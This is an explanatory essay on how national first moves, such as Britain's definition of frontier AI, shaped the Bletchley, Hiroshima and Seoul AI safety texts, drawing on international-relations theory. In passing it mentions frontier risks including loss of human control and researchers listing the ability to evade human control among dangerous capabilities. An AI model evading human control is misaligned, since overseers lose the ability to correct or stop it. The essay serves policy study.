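# How national first moves shape the content of international AI safety agreements

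## What were the Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul processes?

Between May 2023 and May 2024, governments agreed the first international texts written specifically for the most capable AI systems. The Group of Seven (G7) wrote a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process, named after the city where G7 leaders launched it. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. In November 2023, the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint declaration. Six months later, the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted a second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, where governments issued further statements and sixteen companies made their own promises. None of these texts is legally binding.

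Some governments had by then published their own texts. The United States, for instance, announced safety promises by seven AI companies in July 2023, before the G7 had published any part of its code. A *national first move* is a definition, policy, code or agenda that one government publishes before an international text on the subject exists. Other governments may use it as their starting draft, but they may also ignore it or remove its contents during negotiations.

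### The language that already existed

The negotiators of 2023 took much of their vocabulary from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known as the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly rich market democracies. Its 36 members at the time and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, signed up to the Principles on 22 May 2019 (OECD, 2019). An expert group of more than fifty people from governments, companies, trade unions and universities had done the preparatory work in four meetings the previous winter.

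The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes non-OECD members such as China and India, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text.

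Anyone looking for national influence in the later documents has to allow for what they took from the OECD Principles. "Human-centric" and "trustworthy" appear in both the Principles and the opening paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 governments described their code as building on the Principles, and the leaders at Seoul welcomed the latest update to them. If an American document and an international one both call for transparency, the most likely explanation is that both drew on the Principles. But the Principles define an "AI system" in general terms and apply the same five principles to every such system, with no separate category for the most capable models. The idea of singling out those models must have come from somewhere else.

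On 8 November 2023, a week after Bletchley, the OECD also revised its definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and changed one word partly to match other international processes. A fuller revision of its text on 3 May 2024 added deliberate misuse and the need for people to be able to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the Global Partnership on AI of 2020 and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics of 2021 among the early initiatives.

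### Hiroshima

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, under Japan's presidency and half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes them instructing ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The OECD then compiled a report on the members' wide range of concerns: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety.

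The digital ministers met online on 7 September, where they set out ten draft principles for developers and promised a code of conduct based on them (G7, 2023). The leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October (G7, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). The ministers completed the package on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it the same month. The package has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code, and a programme of joint projects (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting*, 2023).

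Only the G7's seven governments and the European Union negotiated these texts. Once the texts were settled, Japan sought wider support, and in May 2024 it launched a Friends Group for countries that back the process. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, puts the Friends Group's membership at 66 countries and regions by March 2026.

### Bletchley

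The British summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps "for the safe development of frontier AI". *Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023. The term excludes single-purpose systems, such as a bank's program for spotting card fraud. A model drops out of the category as better ones appear.

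Guests at the Bletchley summit included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 28 countries and the European Union; New Zealand joined in October 2024. China's presence set the summit apart from the Hiroshima process. According to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, China does not regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places for global negotiation, but sees itself as a founding member of the summit series.

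On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies discussed governments and developers working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in the group. The British government also told Parliament of two other results. One was a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The other was the launch of the first *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

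### Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session of leaders on the first day, and ministers from the two countries chaired a larger session on the second. The leaders of the European Union and the same ten countries that had held the testing discussion at Bletchley adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains the government texts.

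The ministers' list omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. Chinese representatives attended in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but China did not sign the statement. A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, was one of the sixteen firms that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two host governments announced on the first day.

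### Declaration, code and pledge

The documents differ in who makes the promises. In a declaration such as Bletchley's, states say what they recognise and intend. They may encourage developers to behave well, but developers don't sign the declaration, and it doesn't legally require governments to act.

The G7 governments wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* for companies. It lists eleven actions, from testing to labelling AI-generated content. The G7 offers these as "voluntary guidance", so a company commits to nothing until it chooses to apply the code.

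In a pledge, companies make the promise, and governments obtain and announce it. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the firms at Seoul promised to publish a *company safety framework* before the next summit. This is a developer's policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Outsiders can check whether each firm has kept this kind of pledge. By December 2025, twenty companies had joined, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published policy. The pledge sets no penalty for signatories that publish nothing.

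Binding rules on AI exist elsewhere, notably the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. By contrast, Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, regards the summits as largely "pageantry" that yields symbolic texts. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit them with winning concrete commitments from governments and industry. Because the summit texts have no legal force, governments give up little by signing them. Another country's wording can therefore spread through such texts quickly, but its spread is only weak evidence that the signatories were persuaded.

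### What an agreement is about

Much of the argument over these processes is about how to balance two groups of dangers. *Frontier risk* is severe harm from the most capable models, chiefly through biological or cyber misuse or through loss of human control. An example would be a model that guides an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. *Present harms* come from AI already in use. They include disinformation, loss of privacy, loss of jobs and discrimination, such as hiring software that marks down applications from women.

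Present harms and risks from frontier systems overlap. Disinformation, for example, is a present harm that the Bletchley signatories also said frontier systems may amplify. The Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code each cover both kinds of danger, so critics and defenders of these texts mostly disagree about how much weight each kind should get and which should come first.

That choice of weight is part of *framing*, which means deciding which problem an agreement is about, what causes it and who must act. If officials drafting a text on chatbots begin with the virus, the cause is the capability of a few very strong models, and the duties fall on the handful of companies that build them and the government scientists who test them. If they begin with the rejected job applicants, the cause is biased data and careless use, and the duties fall on employers and regulators.

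### The order of events

The national documents and the international ones came out close together, in places within days of each other.

| Date | One government | Several governments together |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk | |
| May 2023 | | G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary commitments by seven companies | |
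| 7 September 2023 | | G7 ministers publish ten draft principles |
| Late October 2023 | The British government publishes a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI | |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI | G7 leaders release the Hiroshima principles and code |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 8 November 2023 | | The OECD revises its definition of an AI system |
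| December 2023 | | The G7 completes the Hiroshima framework |
| May 2024 | | The OECD updates its Principles; the Hiroshima Friends Group starts; the Seoul summit meets |

Who moved first depends partly on whether one counts from a process's launch or from its first text. The Hiroshima process began two months before the White House announced its commitments, but it had not yet produced a text, and the ministers' draft principles came seven weeks after the announcement. In its fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said it intended the commitments to support both Japan's work in the G7 and the coming British summit, and named twenty countries it had already consulted.

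The direction of influence is harder to establish for the texts from the end of October. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* reported the G7 code and the American executive order as news of the same day, while the European Union was still finalising its AI Act. Every G7 member was at Bletchley two days later. Officials working on several drafts in the same weeks can carry phrases between them in any direction, so publication dates alone will not show where a phrase began.

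The companies also overlapped. All seven firms from the White House announcement took part in the testing discussion at Bletchley and signed the pledge at Seoul. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, finds that the G7 code aligns closely with policies its members already had. The earliest governments may have set the terms for the rest, or governments with similar worries may have arrived at similar texts while involving the same companies.

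## Why might the first country to act shape what others later agree?

A government's early text influences what others sign later only if someone carries its wording into the later document. That might be a negotiator who is short of time and needs a draft, or an agency that keeps working after a summit ends. Scholars of international relations have described several ways this can happen, mostly from cases in trade, arms control and the environment. Each works only under certain conditions, and some scholars doubt that timing matters much compared with power.

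### Regimes and how they form

Much of this research starts from the concept of regimes. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defined them as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" on a given issue. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making collective choices. In the trade regime that grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, one norm was that a country should treat all its trading partners alike, while a ceiling on the tariff for imported steel would be a rule.

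Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Keohane, treats agreements as often one-off deals and regimes as the standing arrangements that make such deals easier to reach. Governments can also write rules that nobody expects anyone to follow. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, call the result a "dead letter" regime, and a summit declaration could easily become one.

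Levy and colleagues divide the making of a regime into three stages. During agenda formation, someone frames an issue and it becomes prominent enough for governments to prioritise. During institutional choice, governments bargain until they agree on terms. During operationalisation, they put the agreement into practice, sometimes by setting up an organisation. Just reaching agreement can take two decades.

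In 1991, Oran Young, one of the three, distinguished the kinds of leader who move this process along. Structural leaders turn a state's material power into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leaders devise compromises and broker deals, while intellectual leaders use ideas to shape how others understand the problem. According to Levy and colleagues, intellectual leadership matters most while the agenda is forming, and entrepreneurial leadership matters more during the bargaining.

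A government that publishes a definition before any talks begin is mainly offering ideas. On this account, it should have more influence over the topic of the talks than over the terms agreed. The early history of the climate negotiations is consistent with this. *Leadership and Climate Talks* (2013) reports that individuals had plenty of room to lead at the start, when states were not yet involved. Small "green" states joined later, at about the time opponents of strong action began to organise.

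An early lead can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the issue. In 1914 governments were considering proposals for governing Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. The First World War stopped the talks for six years, and Levy and colleagues describe the regime of 1920 as radically different from those proposals.

### The first draft

Negotiators who want an agreement and would accept several versions of it need a way to settle on one. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can manage this even without talking. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they expected the other person to think of it too, though the station had no special merit as a meeting place. Economists call such an option a *focal point*. A draft that everyone has already read can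 become one, because each delegation expects the others to work from it.

A small game shows how the first country to act can gain from this. Suppose countries A and B must each adopt one of two safety standards for medical equipment, X or Y. A prefers X and B prefers Y, but a mismatch would stop trade and leave both with nothing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

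| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two countries choose at the same time and neither has reason to expect the other to give way, each does best to randomise, choosing its own preferred standard three times in five. They then end up with different standards 52 per cent of the time, and each averages only 1.2 points. If A instead chooses first, in public, and adopts its preferred standard, X, B can follow and get 2 points or refuse and get 0, so B follows. A gets 3 points, and B gets less than it wanted but more than the 1.2 it would have averaged if both had chosen at once.

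This result holds only if B sees A's choice and believes that A won't reverse it. If A could switch easily, B could adopt Y and wait for A to do the same. A voluntary policy paper is easy to reverse, so it commits a government much less than a statute or a new agency does.

B must also have no better alternative. Suppose that B could form a separate group around Y with other countries, which would be worth 2.5 points to B and leave A with nothing. If A announces X, B now leaves. If A announces Y, B stays and gets 3, and A gets 2. A therefore does best by proposing Y, the standard that B prefers. An observer who saw A publish first and B sign later might credit A with great influence, even though A wrote the text to suit B.

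Other problems have a different structure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. If two countries promise to limit their fishing, for example, each is tempted to catch more. A good first draft may settle the wording of such an agreement, but it does nothing to stop cheating. Levy and colleagues note that governments need ways to check compliance in these cases, and need them much less when they only have to choose a common standard. A shared definition of an AI model is closer to the medical standard, while a limit on building AI models is closer to the fishing agreement.

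There is good evidence that negotiators reuse old text. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig, 2019) used text analysis to compare several hundred preferential trade agreements, which lower trade barriers among their members. Most copied a sizeable majority of their content word for word from an earlier agreement, and at least a hundred took 80 per cent or more from a single existing treaty.

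A country can supply much of an agreement's wording without having started the talks. In *Who Wrote the Rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (2016), Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg compared the text of that trade agreement with 74 earlier agreements that its members had signed. The ten closest matches were all agreements of the United States. But the United States, with its very large market, decided to join only in 2008, after Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore had concluded the original pact in 2005. The wording outlasted American membership. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the other eleven countries suspended 22 provisions and kept most of the rest.

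Matching text is limited evidence that one agreement copied another, because both may repeat an earlier source. Two trade agreements may both repeat the GATT, much as AI texts repeat the OECD Principles. The copying rates found in trade agreements also may not apply to summit declarations. Trade agreements run to hundreds of pages, and lawyers reuse whole chapters. When a declaration is only two or three pages long, every delegation has time to argue over each sentence.

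### The powers of a chair

The host of a negotiation can influence the result without publishing anything beforehand. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why governments give a chair power. Large negotiations produce more proposals than anyone can discuss. Governments also hide how much they would concede, so talks may fail even when there is a deal they would all accept. To avoid this, they let the chair manage the agenda, and they privately tell the chair what terms they could accept. They often also let the chair write a single negotiating text to replace the competing proposals.

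These powers help everyone reach a deal, but they also help the chair choose which one. In fishing talks, for example, every government might be willing to accept any total catch between 40,000 and 60,000 tonnes, with only the chair knowing this. If the chair's fleet wants a large catch, the chair can propose 58,000 tonnes, and the others may well sign because each prefers that to no agreement. Tallberg's theory predicts that the chair will steer towards the deal nearest its own preference among those that everyone could accept.

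The rules limit how much the chair can shape an agreement. If every government must consent, fewer deals are possible, so the chair has less to choose from than under majority voting. Where the chair rotates, governments tend to tolerate some self-interest from it because each expects its own turn. Rotation also limits how long any one country has the advantage, so a host's power should be clearest at a single meeting and fade at the next, unless the new host has its own reasons to keep the old agenda. The AI summits have changing hosts and consensus texts, so both limits should apply to them. Their hosts also drew up the guest list, a power that the chair of a standing organisation usually lacks.

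Tallberg's article is theoretical, but he tested its argument in a separate book, mainly on the European Union, where agreements often favour the government that holds the rotating presidency. The article also describes a rival account from sociology, in which chairs succeed because others regard them as legitimate, and lose that standing when they stop acting impartially. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, find some support for this view in global climate talks. They argue that negotiators let a chair mediate on substance only when they trust the chair's competence and good faith. A host that pushes its own priorities too openly may therefore lose the influence that Tallberg's theory predicts.

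### Experts and campaigners

Officials sometimes face a problem that they don't understand well enough to know what their country should want. In the 1980s, few diplomats could judge what certain gases were doing to the ozone layer, so they relied on specialists, whose account of the problem shaped what governments tried to achieve. Haas (1992) calls networks of such specialists *epistemic communities* in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue about them. Members of these networks share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

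Haas describes a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Uncertainty makes officials ask specialists for advice. The specialists then interpret the problem, which includes deciding which causes matter and which remedies are worth discussing. If they win posts in national ministries and international secretariats, their interpretation can persist there after the original uncertainty has passed. Haas cites studies of whaling, ozone, nuclear arms control and trade in services in which experts framed the issue at the start and so secured the outcomes they preferred and excluded others.

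A government that assembles its experts early has an advantage, because other countries may have few specialists of their own and may accept the first coherent account they receive. This advantage weakens if the experts disagree, because each government can then choose the advisers who suit it. Haas also accepts that the international distribution of power strongly limits what experts can achieve. In one of the studies he introduces, on the British and American plans for the post-war economy, agreement among economists mattered only on questions that drew little political attention.

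The evidence for expert influence is narrower than the idea's popularity suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most of the research examines single cases and looks only at groups of scientists. Researchers who study one case at a time are likely to choose cases where experts visibly mattered, so it is hard to say how often governments ignore experts.

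Campaigners work differently, by persuading states that a practice is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, call them *norm entrepreneurs*. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Dunant helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention through it. Armies had treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to treat them as neutrals instead. Such campaigners need an organisation to work through and, before long, governments to take up their cause.

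According to Finnemore and Sikkink, a successful norm passes a tipping point, after which states adopt it quickly, partly because other states have. They suggest that this rarely happens before a third of all states have accepted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, about a third of the total at the time, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. About sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by December. By this measure, the 28 countries at Bletchley, about a seventh of UN members, were well short of a tipping point.

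New Zealand, Australia and Finland moved first on suffrage. Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later, so an early mover need not be a great power. But suffrage was largely a yes-or-no question, and moving early did not give New Zealand control over other countries' voting laws. Finnemore and Sikkink also offer the one-third threshold only as a tentative hypothesis. They acknowledge that many new norms never reach a tipping point and that nobody has a theory of when one will occur.

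They expect norms to spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and when they come from countries that others regard as successful. Governments that feel insecure about their international standing may be the keenest to adopt them. A precise definition from a well-regarded country would therefore be more likely to spread than an equally early statement of general hopes.

### How early steps become hard to reverse

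An early choice may last because of *path dependence*, a process in which early steps make later departures from them harder. Railway gauges are a standard example. EH.net's *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits more from a gauge when more connecting lines use it. A later railway company may therefore lay the common gauge even if it thinks another is better.

The simplest model of early advantage is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, the expected long-run share of red is one half. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected share rises to two thirds. The share stays there on average. For example, the next draw has a 2/3 chance of raising it to 3/4 and a 1/3 chance of lowering it to 1/2.

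2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The same draw matters far less if it comes late. Once the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, one more red draw raises the expected share of red only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. Even after an opening red, blue still has a one in four chance of ending up in the majority.

The urn model rests on strong assumptions. Each newcomer copies earlier choices in proportion to how common they are and has no preferences of its own. No ball leaves the urn, and no player counts for more than another. The urn also starts almost empty, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink stress that new norms always compete with existing ones. If it started with ten balls of each colour, an opening red draw would raise the expected share of red only to 11/21, or about 52 per cent. A powerful country can also undo an early lead. If a large country added ten blue balls at once after the opening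 red draw in the original urn, the expected share of red would fall from two thirds to 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

In the urn, the shares settle down without either colour having to take over, but one option does take over in a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies buyers who choose between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes two types of buyer, each preferring a different technology. Buyers arrive one at a time and are equally likely to be of either type.

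Suppose buyers are choosing between two technologies. Each buyer's favourite is worth two extra points to that buyer, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds half a point to its value. Once one technology is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points, so even buyers who prefer the other one choose it. Because buyers arrive in random order, one technology eventually gets such a lead, and every later buyer then chooses it. Arthur emphasises that the winner isn't necessarily the more efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

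This is close to what *lock-in* means in politics, where an early choice persists even though later participants prefer another and try to change it. But Arthur's buyers decide separately, whereas governments can talk to each other and switch together. Sweden made a coordinated switch in 1967, when it moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day. Governments could similarly replace a definition at a single summit if enough of them wanted to, so it would be locked in only if something else discouraged switching.

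Politics may make early choices hard to change. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once a government has started on them. A summary in the Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes his reasons. Politics depends on collective action, so a person or government that abandons an arrangement on its own often gains little. Institutions are closely connected, so changing one may mean changing others. People with authority can use it to gain more power. Politics is complex and opaque, which makes mistakes harder to recognise than in a market.

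These conditions hold much better for an agency with staff, a budget and legal duties than for a phrase in a non-binding text. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that writers apply the term to almost any process in which they can claim to find increasing returns. Anyone making the argument for a particular case has to say who would lose what by changing course.

### Power, and the option of leaving

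Some scholars think that looking for such mechanisms misses the main cause. The political economist Susan Strange, whom Krasner names as the leading sceptic about regimes, argued that the concept hides the interests and power that drive behaviour, and that regimes are "only too easily upset" when either shifts. On this view, an early text lasts as long as it suits the strongest states.

Krasner later made a related argument in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Governments dealing with matters such as radio frequencies and satellites generally wanted a common arrangement but disagreed about which one, much like countries A and B. Krasner argued that the distribution of power explained the results, because powerful states could decide who took part, change the payoffs with threats or rewards, and determine who moved first. If so, moving first is often a sign of power, and a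 researcher who finds that early movers do well may be measuring the effect of their power rather than the effect of moving first.

Daniel Drezner reached a similar conclusion about regulation in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). In his account, the governments with the largest markets, above all the United States and the European Union, decide whether the world's rules converge. Foreign firms must meet these governments' rules to sell in their markets, so other countries have reason to adopt the same rules. When these governments disagree, rival standards survive regardless of which came first. The Pacific trade agreement fits this argument well, but women's suffrage does not.

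Levy and colleagues think the power argument is overstated. They report that recent case studies gave little support to the theory that regimes need a dominant state. They also object to Krasner's 1991 account of bargaining between governments, which took the available deals as given and asked who got the best one. They argue that negotiators creating a regime often don't know what deals are possible and have to invent them. If so, an early proposal could matter by adding an option that nobody had considered.

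They also show that regimes can outlast the conditions that produced them. The GATT survived the relative decline of the American economy from the 1970s. When relations between the Soviet bloc and the West worsened between 1979 and 1984, the arrangements on the Baltic environment, Berlin and trade between the two German states kept working. Over the same years, cooperation suffered on the treatment of foreign journalists and on military confidence-building in Europe, where the two sides had not formed regimes. This comparison is better evidence than the survival of a single treaty, although governments may have formed regimes in the areas where cooperation was already easier. None of the arrangements between the two German states remained after East Germany ceased to exist.

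Krasner wrote in *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982) that regimes may change only some time after the power and interests behind them. A text that survives for a year or two after a change of government may therefore just be lagging behind that change. It would need to survive considerably longer, or withstand determined opposition, before anyone could say that it had influence of its own.

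Governments that dislike an agreement can also take the subject to another forum. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Kal Raustiala and David Victor, 2004) examines the rules on who owns seeds and other plant material. Governments had dealt with the question in the UN's food organisation, a biodiversity treaty and the world trade rules, none of which had authority over the others. The paper calls such a set of overlapping institutions a *regime complex*. States look for the forum that suits them, and the rules of one may conflict with those of another. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Robert Keohane and David Victor, 2011) describes a similar set of institutions for climate policy.

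A country that uses another forum is taking the outside option that B had in the second version of the game. This makes early influence harder to judge, because the first text may keep all its wording in its own forum while governments settle the important questions in another. In that case, someone who followed only the original meetings would see that the wording had lasted but miss that those meetings now mattered little.

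### How to tell whether an early choice lasted

An early choice can persist in the wording of later texts, in the topics governments discuss at their meetings, and in the organisations they set up. These effects need separate tests because one often lasts without the others. For example, a phrase can stay in a preamble long after governments have dropped the subject from their agenda.

| What might last | Evidence that it lasted | Evidence against lock-in |
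|---|---|---|
| Wording | Texts under later hosts repeat a distinctive phrase with the same meaning | Negotiators drop the phrase, or keep it and change what it covers |
| Agenda | The same danger keeps the main sessions and the concrete commitments | A new host changes the subject and other governments go along at little cost |
| Institutions | A body keeps its task, staff and budget after its founders leave office | A later government closes the body or changes its task without much resistance |

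Krasner distinguishes changes within a regime, which alter its rules and procedures, from changes of the regime itself, which alter its principles and norms. Renaming an AI safety institute would be a change within the regime if the institute's purpose stayed the same. Participants may disagree about which kind of change has happened. When the GATT began to grant special treatment to developing countries, rich countries described it as a temporary exception to equal treatment, while spokesmen for poorer countries saw a new principle of redistribution. Budgets and published tasks are better evidence of which kind of change has happened than the participants' descriptions.

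Persistence is also weak evidence of lock-in when nobody has tried to change anything. Later governments may keep a definition because they agree with it, or because they don't care enough to object. Better evidence comes from cases where a government with some power wanted something different and worked for it. If it failed, or succeeded only with great difficulty, the early choice constrained later choices to some extent. If it succeeded easily, there was no lock-in at that point, however long the early choice had lasted. And if a subject disappears from the agenda and returns after an accident or a sudden technical advance, the new event is a more likely explanation than the original choice.

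## How did a British definition of frontier AI enter the Bletchley Declaration?

The British government's AI policy of March 2023 dealt only briefly with frontier risk, but by the autumn the government had a definition of frontier AI and was organising a summit about it. The Bletchley Declaration repeats most of that definition word for word. Much of the wording originated outside Britain, in a very similar definition that four American technology companies had published in July.

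### How the subject changed

British governments often set out their plans in a white paper before they legislate. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published on 29 March, proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own fields, and ministers planned no new law at first. In one example, a fictional recruitment firm uses software that shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against some groups. The equality and data protection regulators would write joint guidance for such firms.

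The white paper has a separate section on *foundation models*, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots. Ministers thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models, because early rules might stifle innovation. They listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence, along with biological risks from AI, among the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a central unit should monitor. They also raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models above a certain size, measured by computing power. In March, ministers already saw foundation models as a chance for Britain to "set global norms", but they had not yet connected that ambition to frontier risk.

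*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that wish back to 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. The committee considered the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence.

Pressure for a different policy built quickly in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. At about the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the government's plan as "toothless exhortation".

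On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and describes Britain as well placed to lead international talks on safeguards. It does not mention a summit, but according to Ritchie and colleagues, the three executives argued that Britain could lead one. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by all three, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June.

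The government also turned an existing body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, towards safety. It had set aside £100 million for the taskforce, mainly to build up British capability in foundation models and encourage their adoption. It now put the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, in charge. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit.

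Accounts of this change credit different people. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects the June announcement with policymakers' panic after the extinction statement. Ritchie and colleagues give a larger role to the company heads and to researchers outside government. Theirs is partly an insider's account, since one of those colleagues, Markus Anderljung, was also the lead author of the paper that helped make "frontier AI" a policy term. The official record confirms only that Sunak and the executives discussed existential threats and British leadership shortly before he announced a summit.

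The British government chose the summit's subject before it had settled on definitions. Sunak announced a summit on AI safety in June, and the definitions that British officials later drew on appeared in July.

Britain's first move was to offer a definition and an agenda, which it didn't follow up with rules at home. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak complained that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, but said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

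### Two definitions from July 2023

People had been using the phrase "frontier AI" for years. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, found early examples in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, had promised work on "frontier AI-related science issues", and Chinese researchers used the phrase in articles on medicine and finance in 2019. These uses seem to have meant only "cutting-edge".

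The phrase acquired a narrower meaning on 6 July 2023, when Anderljung and many co-authors, some from OpenAI, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. As Making Science Public quotes it, the paper applies the term to "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. According to the paper, such models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the capabilities tend to spread. Four days later, in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Anderljung and two colleagues gave examples of dangerous capabilities, including designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software and evading human control.

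On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body for safety research and good practice. In OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the body counts a large machine-learning model as a frontier model if it can handle many kinds of task and its abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present" in the strongest models that already exist.

The researchers define frontier AI by how dangerous a model is, while the companies define it by how capable a model is compared with others. Suppose a model can help someone design a chemical weapon, and ten stronger models then appear. The older model is still frontier AI under the researchers' definition, because it can do the same damage, but it no longer counts under the companies' definition. A record-breaking model that plainly had no dangerous abilities would count for the companies but not for the researchers.

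Taken literally, the companies' test would also have excluded their own products. GPT-4 would have failed because it was the most advanced existing model and could not exceed its own capabilities. Yet the Forum admitted only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models.

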